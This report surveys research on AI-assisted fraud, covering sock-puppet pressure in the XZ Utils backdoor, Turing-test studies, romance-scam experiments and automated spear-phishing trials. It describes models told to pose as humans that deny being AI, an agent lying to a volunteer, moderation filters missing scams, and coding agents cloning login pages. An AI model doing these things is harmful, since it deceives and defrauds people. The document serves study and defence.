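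AI can help with the parts of the fraud that used to require good English or the right face. The FBI said in a January 2025 notice that North Korean workers had used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews, but it didn't say how many. The fraud also worked without a chatbot, since the 2022 advisory came out six months before ChatGPT. The FBI also warned that some workers, once discovered, had demanded payment for code and data they had stolen from their employers.

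The delivery address was the hardest part to fake, because a company can post a laptop only to a physical location. This is why the scheme needed Chapman and why the FBI advises employers to do as much of their hiring as possible in person.

### Pressure on a tired maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" said nothing would happen until there was a new maintainer, and "Dennis Ens" asked why Collin didn't hand the work over. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby, that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role.

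Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish new versions of the compression software XZ Utils. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a hidden back door. On affected machines, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote server. Shortly afterwards, another little-known account, "Hans Jansen", urged the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the new version.

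Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door by accident. He noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Few widely used systems had installed the new versions by then.

Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, or whether it was one person or several. The time stamps on the work mostly suggest East Asia, and a few fit Eastern Europe, but anyone can change a computer's time zone. The link between the complaining accounts and this operation is an inference. The accounts had almost no history elsewhere, appeared when Jia Tan needed them, and disappeared afterwards. They were believable partly because real users of free software can be just as rude.

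A check on Jia Tan's login would have found nothing wrong, because whoever created the account always controlled it. More than two years of mostly sound work had also given the account a real reputation. Two or three complainers were enough, and they didn't need a reputation as long as they looked like separate people to a maintainer who had no way to check.

### Could invented crowds fake public agreement?

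Collin was reasonable to take several complaints more seriously than one. Suppose a user is twice as likely to complain if a project is neglected as if it isn't. Ten independent complaints then favour neglect by about 1,000 to one (2¹⁰). If one ordinary user writes all ten under different names, they favour it by only two to one, and if the writer is hostile, they may not be evidence of neglect at all.

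Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that AI could exploit this mistake across a whole society. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary their posts, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. They would join unrelated communities, learn how each one talks, introduce the same view into all of them and like one another's posts. Someone who met the view among gardeners, veterans and football fans might mistake it for a broad consensus and move towards it.

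Parts of this already exist. The writing from the Zurich accounts was good enough to persuade strangers, and an AI agent in a British test invented accounts. But Schroeder and colleagues say the political harms depend on things like how platforms rank posts. The best measurement they cite is of a large Twitter campaign that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran in 2016 with human-operated accounts. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its material, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout.

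Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which those measurements might miss. The first point is right about producing posts, but the Russian campaign seems to have had as much trouble getting them seen. Cheaper posts don't reach more people unless the platform's ranking system promotes them or real users share them. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of covert campaigns that used language models and still failed to gain traction.

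The Zurich experiment doesn't fill this gap. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together. It tested whether an invented person can persuade someone who has invited counterarguments, whereas a swarm is supposed to influence people who haven't, by making a view look popular. The XZ Utils case did involve a group, but it was tiny and targeted one person. The evidence that false consensus can influence people is therefore much stronger for a maintainer, a committee or a small forum than for an electorate.

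A false crowd may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few visitors. They think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. If so, a chatbot could later give people a claim that was repeated on hundreds of sites, with no sign that it came from a single source.

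Investigators have usually found coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as identical posts or simultaneous activity. Language models make it easy to vary the wording, and a patient operator can vary the timing, but the accounts still have to promote the same thing, and investigators can look for that. However, real supporters of a cause also post in bursts and repeat one another's arguments, so a detector sensitive enough to catch a careful operator's accounts will sometimes flag theirs too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could also discredit real opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots.

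## Passing as human and winning trust in conversation

Befriending a stranger under an invented identity means keeping that identity consistent for weeks while the stranger asks questions. Most of the labour in a romance scam goes into this. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asian compounds, and mapped the staff of one division of about 300 in Myanmar. In that division, 87 percent of the staff only found victims and talked to them. Once a victim trusted the persona, senior staff took over and extracted the money.

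### Staying in character

A persona needs a consistent life story that doesn't invite awkward questions. One trafficking survivor told the researchers that she had played a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask for details about that work. The persona must also draw on earlier conversations, since someone who mentions her mother's operation on Monday expects a question about it on Tuesday. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and without extra software it can't track how much time has passed between messages. It also writes only when prompted, whereas friends sometimes write first.

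Replying too quickly can give a program away. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review, mentions overly quick replies and too few typing errors as reasons why ChatGPT might not seem human. In the experiments behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Unlike Vinge's Mailman, which used delay to hide how slow it was, a modern program has to hide how fast it is. A timer is enough to do this, so although an instant essay is good evidence of a machine, a believable pause doesn't show that the writer is human.

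Gressel and colleagues told three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) to play a human persona, then asked each model whether it was a bot, using five versions of the question 20 times each. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. Answering honestly would have required them to disobey their operator.

The program must also time its requests. If a request comes too early, the victim may leave, and the operator loses very little by waiting another week.

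ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, avoided most of these problems by playing a psychotherapist. It picked out key words and turned the user's statements into questions, so it didn't need a personal history. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) notes that Weizenbaum called the experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". In 2007 the security firm PC Tools warned of CyberLover, a Russian program that flirted with people in chat rooms and collected their names, contact details and photographs. Its targets were probably easy to fool, since people who flirt with strangers online want the conversation to go well.

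### Choosing between a person and a program

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They first released their results in 2025.

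Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, and a typical game had eight messages. All the programs delayed their replies according to the length of the messages. Some models got a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges could spot a weak program.

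The table shows how often the judge picked the program as the human.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
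| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 percent of its 254 five-minute games, so the judges picked the real person only 27 percent of the time. If they could not tell the two witnesses apart, they would have picked the real person half the time. The judges were noticing some difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

The persona accounted for much of this success. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. In Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), Bergen says the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

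Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23 percent of the five-minute games. A few probably weren't trying, but others chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Judges compare a witness with their idea of a chatbot as well as their idea of a person, and both ideas can be out of date.

For the 15-minute version, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people on Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, and the fall from 76 to 59 percent may be due more to the change of model than to the longer games. Llama 3.1 allows a fairer comparison because the persona and the source of participants stayed the same. Its rate fell from 65 to 56 percent, which could easily be chance. In the five-minute games, judges also did better against Llama when they talked for longer, so extra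 time may help judges a little, but it did not help enough to make either model detectable.

Judges mostly chose questions that didn't work well. They made small talk in 61 percent of the shorter games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half of them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, presumably because models' training data includes a great deal about both. Only 12 percent of games included the tests of knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined.

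Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the program's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so it isn't clear that teaching these tactics would help. Verdicts were most reliable when judges based them on how directly a witness handled questions, or on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know. Familiarity with chatbots did not consistently improve accuracy. The students were somewhat more accurate than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but GPT-4.5 fooled most of them too.

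These results show that a program can give people a false belief about whom they are talking to within minutes, even when they know that one of their two conversation partners is a machine. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told Dolan. The researchers had instructed the models to lie, so the test doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted. It also doesn't show that anyone trusted them, because a judge can decide that a witness is human without liking it or being willing to lend it money.

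### Longer games and judges with inside knowledge

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In an earlier experiment of this type, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland struggled to pass as majority Finns.

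In May 2026, 36 people played games lasting 30 to 100 minutes against ChatGPT 5.2. At the end, 17 judges had identified the human, 16 had chosen the program and three were undecided. The sample is too small to say that judges were exactly at chance, since the true success rate among those who decided could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 68 percent. The games also contained less conversation than their length suggests, because the judges asked a median of only five questions and had to answer somebody else's questions in the meantime. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games contained more conversation.

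Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own role, which suggests that a newer model can work out how to seem human when asked. The system did have one advantage, since it matched the length of each answer to the human's.

The judges' favourite clue, colloquial Finnish, was again misleading. They cited it as a sign that the writer was human in 23 exchanges, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Language had been the most accurate clue in earlier games between people because outsiders struggle with local speech, but language models don't have that difficulty. The judges did best when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though only half of them tried this.

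Inside knowledge sometimes helps people spot a machine. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers where the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experience were nearly useless. Perhaps a borrowed answer about being in love sounds right because nearly everyone has read about it, whereas a climber can compare an answer about climbing with a specific memory. Knowing the person being imitated may not be enough, though the evidence is thin. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues had a program imitate one of the researchers, and that researcher's friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which could be chance.

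People also sometimes mistake language models for humans in group conversation. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, which mixed 17 people and 19 language models in three-minute group chats. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants who read group discussions picked out the human ones 61 percent of the time, and longer discussions made no significant difference. Readers like these would often take an invented group for a real one.

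### A week of friendly messages

None of these judges had a relationship with the program. Gressel and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could build one and then use it. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and introduced each volunteer to two partners on WhatsApp, one a person and the other an AI agent. For seven days, the volunteers texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, believing that both were human.

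Both partners followed the same general plan, taken from real scammers' manuals but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished.

The volunteers rated their trust in each partner on standard questionnaires. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007), so a gap this large would be rare if the volunteers had trusted the partners equally. It did best on emotional trust and on feeling connected. Its lead on reliability was weaker and could be due to chance. The volunteers also sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener", and another called talking to it "almost addictive".

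About ten volunteers (46 percent) agreed to install the app the AI recommended, and about four (18 percent) agreed to install the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but the percentages alone don't show whether it is. Every volunteer got both requests, so only those who agreed to one and refused the other help show which partner was more persuasive. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people favoured the AI and none favoured the human, a split that would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, the figure would rise to about 7 percent. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some people may just have wanted the tool more.

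The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Professional scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota, so they might have done better. The trust scores are good evidence that a program can win more trust than a briefly trained amateur.

Some volunteers had doubts during the week, usually because their partner seemed to know too much. The agent responded with ordinary excuses. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful. When one volunteer asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, it said it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it.

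After the experiment, Gressel and colleagues told the 22 volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI, and 20 correctly said which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. Hindsight could explain why the clues seemed obvious afterwards, but it can't explain why so many volunteers chose the right partner when guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The volunteers had evidently noticed real differences during the week and explained them away, because nobody had given them a reason to suspect a machine.

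This suggests that a long conversation offers more chances to detect a program than a five-minute test does. Unlike Jones and Bergen's judges, these volunteers were not warned about the machine, but they had much more evidence to judge from. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were older than some in the later Turing tests, and a newer model might leave fewer clues.

### Conversations with nothing to flag

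AI companies offer filters that developers can use to catch harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam conversations, along with tax scams, shopping scams and ordinary chats, to test three of these filters. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40 percent of the romance conversations for realism.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter flagged 98 percent of the tax scams and 76 percent of the shopping scams, but only 2 percent of the romance scams. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19 percent of the romance scams, and Google's Perspective flagged 2 percent. When the researchers read the flagged romance conversations, they found that every alert was a mistake and that none of the three filters had detected the scam itself. OpenAI's tool had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

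OpenAI's and Google's tools are mainly meant to catch abusive language, so it isn't surprising that they missed friendly fraud. They also missed the tax scams. The researchers' conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, which left little in any single message for a filter to detect, since asking about someone's day or remembering their sister's name is normal, considerate behavior.

Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. The app carrying the messages could in principle do this. But the company that supplies the language model may never see the talk of investment, because the scam compounds hand the victim to senior staff before that stage begins.

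### Persuasion that needs no disguise

Persuading people is a separate skill from passing as human, and an AI can do it without claiming any identity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. Chats in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a non-political chat.

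Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, and by 9.7 points when they returned after two coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points, and no individual human's estimated effect was higher than its average.

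The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of a human debater, that number fell to about 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100.

A fraudster who uses AI to pose as a human has to give up some persuasiveness to be believable. The AI beats experts by answering instantly and at great length, but this also makes it look like a machine. If it slows down enough to pass for a person, it argues about as well as a champion debater, which is still much better than most people. One operator can also run many copies.

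Posing as human may add little to an AI's arguments about policy, since earlier research cited in the same paper found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The disguise matters more in a romance scam, because the victim's affection depends on believing there is a person at the other end. After Gressel and colleagues revealed the AI, one volunteer said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

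An AI can also lie about the subject while being honest about itself. In the persuasion experiments, false claims were about as strongly associated with changes of mind as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

In the experiment closest to fraud, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Such fading would hardly matter to a thief, who needs the effect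 to last only until the transfer goes through, though it would matter a great deal to a political campaign.

### Would it work on people who never signed up?

All these experiments used volunteers, who may be easier to reach and keep in conversation than a fraudster's targets. Gressel and colleagues required 15 minutes of conversation a day with each partner, whereas a real target can block the number after the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. The paper on persuasion acknowledges that conversations of 14 minutes are hard to get outside a paid survey. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate what a hostile program could achieve.

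A Turing-test judge knows that one witness is a machine, can compare it with a real human, and has no task except to choose between them. A real target, such as a lonely person on a dating app, has none of these advantages. In Gressel and colleagues' study, almost all the volunteers could identify the program once they knew to look for one, which shows how much a warning matters.

Both points can be true, because they concern different stages of a fraud. Laboratory experiments exaggerate how many people will keep talking, but those that warn participants about machines probably underestimate how many of the people who keep talking will be fooled. Scammers make up for the people who stop replying by contacting huge numbers and quickly dropping anyone poor, suspicious or slow to reply. If only one stranger in 200 stayed for a week, and one in ten of those did what the persona asked, less than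 a quarter of the rate in the WhatsApp experiment, a program that contacted 100,000 people would still have 50 victims. Sustaining the 500 friendships needed to get them would take a large human workforce but only a modest amount of computing.

No published study measures how often such a program succeeds against real victims. The best evidence of actual use comes from interviews with 34 insiders, which Gressel and colleagues began in late 2024. All 34 said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers routinely used such tools to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. None of the insiders reported a program that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle they described was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

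## Automating targeted phishing from research to reply

A program that keeps up a false friendship for weeks competes with very cheap labour. Spear phishing is easier to automate at a profit, because most of the work is researching the target before sending any email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves researching four people and writing the emails by hand. It took about 34 minutes per person, roughly 23 to gather facts and 10 to write the email. Their software did the same job for about four cents.

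### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants logins from a university where Ruth Evans lectures in engineering. He first needs a list of targets. Programs could collect addresses from web pages long before language models existed, but somebody had to decide who was worth a tailored email. Now that each tailored email costs a few cents, he can write to everyone. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) started with only email addresses. The list may contain mundane errors. Ruth may have left, or may have no access to anything he wants.

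Next, software collects public facts about her. Older scripts worked on sites whose layout the programmer knew, such as the social networks that Jagatic and colleagues used. Czybik and colleagues' program searched the web for each address and downloaded the first five results. If two engineers are called Ruth Evans, some of the facts may be about the other one.

The next step is to turn the facts into a profile. A mail-merge program could insert a name and a department from a spreadsheet, but a person had to fill in the spreadsheet. A language model can read a staff page that lists 40 people and pick out the lines about Ruth, though it may credit her with the project of someone listed next to her. It can also infer things she never stated, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

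Attackers used to choose one pretext for the whole list, and that choice strongly affects how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field test on 7,225 students in which an email threatening their course registration had a click rate of 37.3 percent, against an average of 13.3 percent across all eight versions. A language model can pick a sender and a story for each person, perhaps an invitation for a researcher to review a paper. But the model has more information about universities in general than about hers, and may sign the email from an office that doesn't exist.

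Phishing software used to write emails by filling gaps in a template. A language model can write a different email for every target, in any common language, so filters have no repeated text to match.

The target of a phishing email may write back with a question, such as which paper the email refers to. Simple programs could send canned answers, but a person had to handle unexpected questions. A language model can now answer them and keep track of what it has said, though each reply is another chance to contradict itself. Security specialists told The National that a person may still need to step in when a target becomes suspicious.

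Finally, the attacker can learn from the results. Marketing software has long compared the click rates of different emails. Heiding and colleagues' tool gave every recipient a unique link, recorded who clicked, and could use the results to revise its instructions and templates. But detecting a small improvement, such as an increase in click rate from 10 to 12 percent, takes about 3,800 emails of each version by the usual statistical standards. A tool that learns from clicks may also get better at making people curious without obtaining more passwords.

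### The 2024 experiment

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched, written and sent by software | 54% |
| The same software, with a person allowed to make corrections | 56% |

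The software's profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. In 8 percent they described the right person but contained little information, and in 4 percent they described the wrong person. Participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made the profiling easier.

In the mixed group, people changed the text of 48 percent of the emails, usually by a few words at most. The groups were too small for the difference between 54 and 56 percent to be meaningful. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent.

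In an earlier trial with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30 to 44 percent, and emails built on an expert method had rates of 69 to 79 percent. The software probably improved between this trial and the 2024 experiment, but the experts' click rate also fell, so differences in the emails and the participants must explain part of why the gap closed. The journal version of the 2024 experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates as the earlier version.

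The experts also had a handicap because they sent one email to their whole group, an offer of research work broad enough to suit students of any subject, whereas the software wrote to each person about their own interests. The experiment therefore compared automated personal emails with a good mass email, and didn't test the software against an expert who had studied each target.

### A trial on 7,741 people

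Czybik and colleagues compared generic, automated personalized, and human-written personalized phishing emails during a university's phishing awareness training. They used only open-weight models on their own machines, as a careful criminal might, because an AI company cannot see what happens there. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 percent of recipients, automated personalized emails from 10.0 percent, and personalized emails written by people from 24.2 percent.

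According to the security firm Phishing Tackle, only about 100 people got the handwritten emails, so their rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17 to 34 percent, still well above the automated rate. People remained much better at this than the software, although larger models and a more thorough search might narrow the gap.

The model's gain came from researching the targets. Phishing Tackle reports 4.1 percent for generic emails written by people and 3.7 percent for those written by a language model, so the model's prose alone gave no advantage. Personalising each email cost about three cents.

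Recipients clicked most often when the program had found a low to medium amount of information about them. People with more public information about them may get more unsolicited mail and be warier of it, or the program may have had more chances to choose an irrelevant detail.

All these rates are far below the 54 percent that Heiding and colleagues reported in 2024. Their participants had agreed to receive emails matched to their interests, while Czybik and colleagues' recipients had not, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect from strangers.

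### When personal details backfire

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) looked at which details help a phishing email work. The researchers asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had GPT-4o write eight emails to each of them, and collected 1,436 ratings. The participants knew that every email was fake.

| What the model knew | Average rating for convincingness, out of 100 | Would open the link |
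|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Compared with using the workplace alone, only the last step up clearly increased the share of people who would open the link. That share was highest, at 47.3 percent, for emails in which a named person mentioned the real coworker, but the model determined which emails used this tactic, so the comparison is not a fair test of it.

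A wrong detail could make an email unconvincing. One participant was asked for lesson plans, which were not part of the job, and another got an email from an events team that did not exist at their workplace. The model made such mistakes even though participants had supplied the facts themselves, and an attacker relying on web searches would presumably get more of them. Of 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, often because colleagues would have called or used a chat program. Deadlines, a standard feature of phishing, drew 43 positive comments and 39 negative ones.

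These are answers to a survey. Participants had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting the email and reporting it. They could not choose to ignore it, which is probably what most people do with most suspicious mail.

### Clicks, passwords and money

A click shows interest and occasionally lets an attacker install something, but the attacker usually also needs a password or a payment. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the first two steps on 9,129 employees of a large American university. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails that appeared to come from inside the university.

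| Pretext | Clicked, professional's email | Clicked, GPT-4's email | Entered login details, professional's email | Entered login details, GPT-4's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor wants information about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| The university offers glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| An unknown colleague offers remote work | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

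GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse pretext. The pretext mattered far more than the writer, and it also affected what people did after clicking. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor email then entered login details, compared with 23 percent for the job offer. An attacker who counted only clicks would underestimate how much better the supervisor email works.

Real phishing campaigns appear to succeed with a smaller share of the people who visit their sites. Bethany and colleagues cite earlier research on criminal phishing sites, where at least 7.42 percent of visitors gave up their login details and then suffered fraudulent transactions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 44 percent of clickers who entered details at the university, because it leaves out people who gave up their details but had no fraudulent transactions.

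None of the trials described here measured stolen money. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California and reported that they had "compromised" 11 percent of the volunteers. These 12 people had clicked a link, which led to an explanation of the study and didn't ask for a password. The trial included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

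One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that a real scam had recently deceived him completely, but his bank stopped the payment. He would count as a victim in a tally of clicks or passwords but not in a tally of losses. The FBI's figures for Americans over 60, which Heiding and Lermen cite, record nearly $4.9 billion in losses from online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim. They don't include people who clicked but lost no money.

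### Building the page behind the link

To collect a password, the attacker usually needs a copy of a login page. Kits for copying well-known sites existed before language models, but copying a page that only one company uses took a programmer's time. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) gave coding agents a screenshot of a site and asked them to reproduce it, pretending it was for teaching, and none of the agents refused.

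Of the 37 models in the results table, 16 failed to produce a working page in any of five attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex produced one every time, and its pages scored 92 percent for similarity to the original. GPT-5-Codex made the closest copies but produced a working page in only two of five attempts. The Claude and Gemini models that produced working pages scored between 17 and 25 percent.

The similarity scale runs from the worst page in the set to the best, so 100 percent means the closest copy in the set. That copy might still look wrong to an employee who uses the real page every day. No people judged the pages. Malloy and Tegawende also suggest that some models may have recognised the purpose and deliberately done poor work.

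### When is a victim worth pursuing?

The security researcher Cormac Herley proposed a simple model of an attacker who contacts many people and then spends time on those who respond:

profit = *N*[*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*]

- *N* is the number of people he contacts.
- *d* is the fraction who would really pay if he pursued them.
- *t* is the fraction of those people whom he does pursue.
- *G* is his net gain from each of them.
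- *f* is the fraction of everyone else whom he pursues by mistake, because they looked promising.
- *C* is what he wastes on each mistake.

Suppose a scammer contacts a million people, 100 of whom would pay. The scammer pursues half of those 100 and gains $2,000 from each, or $100,000 in all, but also pursues 1 percent of the others, 9,999 people who will never pay. If human staff spend $20 of labour on each of these 9,999 people, the total cost is $199,980 and the scammer loses about $100,000 overall. If a program does the same work for 20 cents each, the total cost is about $2,000 and the scammer gains about $98,000.

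If pursuing someone who won't pay costs an attacker $20, he breaks even only if at least one person in 5,000 would pay. At 20 cents, one in 500,000 is enough, so groups that were too sceptical or too poor to bother with become worth contacting.

The model also explains why some fraudsters tell stories that most people find absurd. Suppose an absurd story puts off a fifth of the real victims but nine-tenths of the time-wasters, which changes *t* to 0.4 and *f* to 0.001. With human staff, the $100,000 loss becomes a profit of about $60,000, because hardly anyone answers except people who will pay. With a program, the same story lowers the profit from $98,000 to $80,000. Because a program makes conversation cheap, it removes the reason for absurd stories, so the model predicts that automated fraud will use more believable pretexts.

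The formula leaves out the cost of personalising the first message, which at three cents each for a million emails would take $30,000 out of the $98,000. It also leaves out the costs of building the software, getting through mail filters and moving the money, as well as the risk of prison. It assumes that a program closes as many deals as a person would, and that the attacker has no competition. If ten gangs used the same software, they would be competing for the same 100 people.

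Heiding and colleagues made their own estimate, which includes $16,120 to develop the tool and a minute of human time per email. If the attacker's time is worth the average Russian wage, the attack breaks even at 10,213 targets. That figure assumes that 54 percent of people click, and it relies on guesses that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payoff (a rate from legitimate marketing) and that each payoff averages $136. With Czybik and colleagues' click rate of 10 percent, the break-even point rises to about 90,000 targets, and an attacker whose time is worth the average American wage loses money however many emails he sends.

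### What criminals do with it

Bethany and colleagues cite a study of 113 million emails at 92 organisations, from before language models were common, in which most attackers using hijacked employee accounts sent generic messages, even though they could have used the victim's mailbox to personalise them. Presumably a message from a colleague's real address worked well enough. Easier personalisation would help such attackers less than it would help outsiders.

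Reports from AI companies show models helping with many parts of an attack under human direction. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to The National. The tool helped the criminal break into networks, analyse stolen data and prepare extortion demands, some exceeding $500,000. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, human operators still selected the targets and reviewed what the software had stolen. OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, according to Heiding and Lermen.

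The specialists The National interviewed agree that people still set the goals, oversee the attacks and control the collection of the money. They work for security and consulting firms, which have little commercial reason to play down the threat. An AI company, however, sees only what happens on its own systems. Its reports would not include a gang that ran open-weight models privately, using a set-up like the one in Czybik and colleagues' trial, and such operations are the most likely to run without much human attention.

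Police figures can't show how much phishing AI writes, because a victim of a well-written email has no way to know whether a person or a program wrote it. The overall trend can't show this either. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

Herley's model also fits the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, where forced labour had kept *C* low without a program.

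### Training people to notice

Companies commonly send their own employees fake phishing emails and show advice to anyone who clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of one company, found that this did not work when reading the advice was voluntary, which contradicted earlier research. Warnings at the top of suspicious emails did work, and short ones worked as well as detailed ones.

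*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) tested ways to improve the training. Training employees later, when they were under less time pressure, was as effective as training them right after the click. Rewards did not help. The training also made some employees overconfident, and it could do more harm than good if they stop checking.

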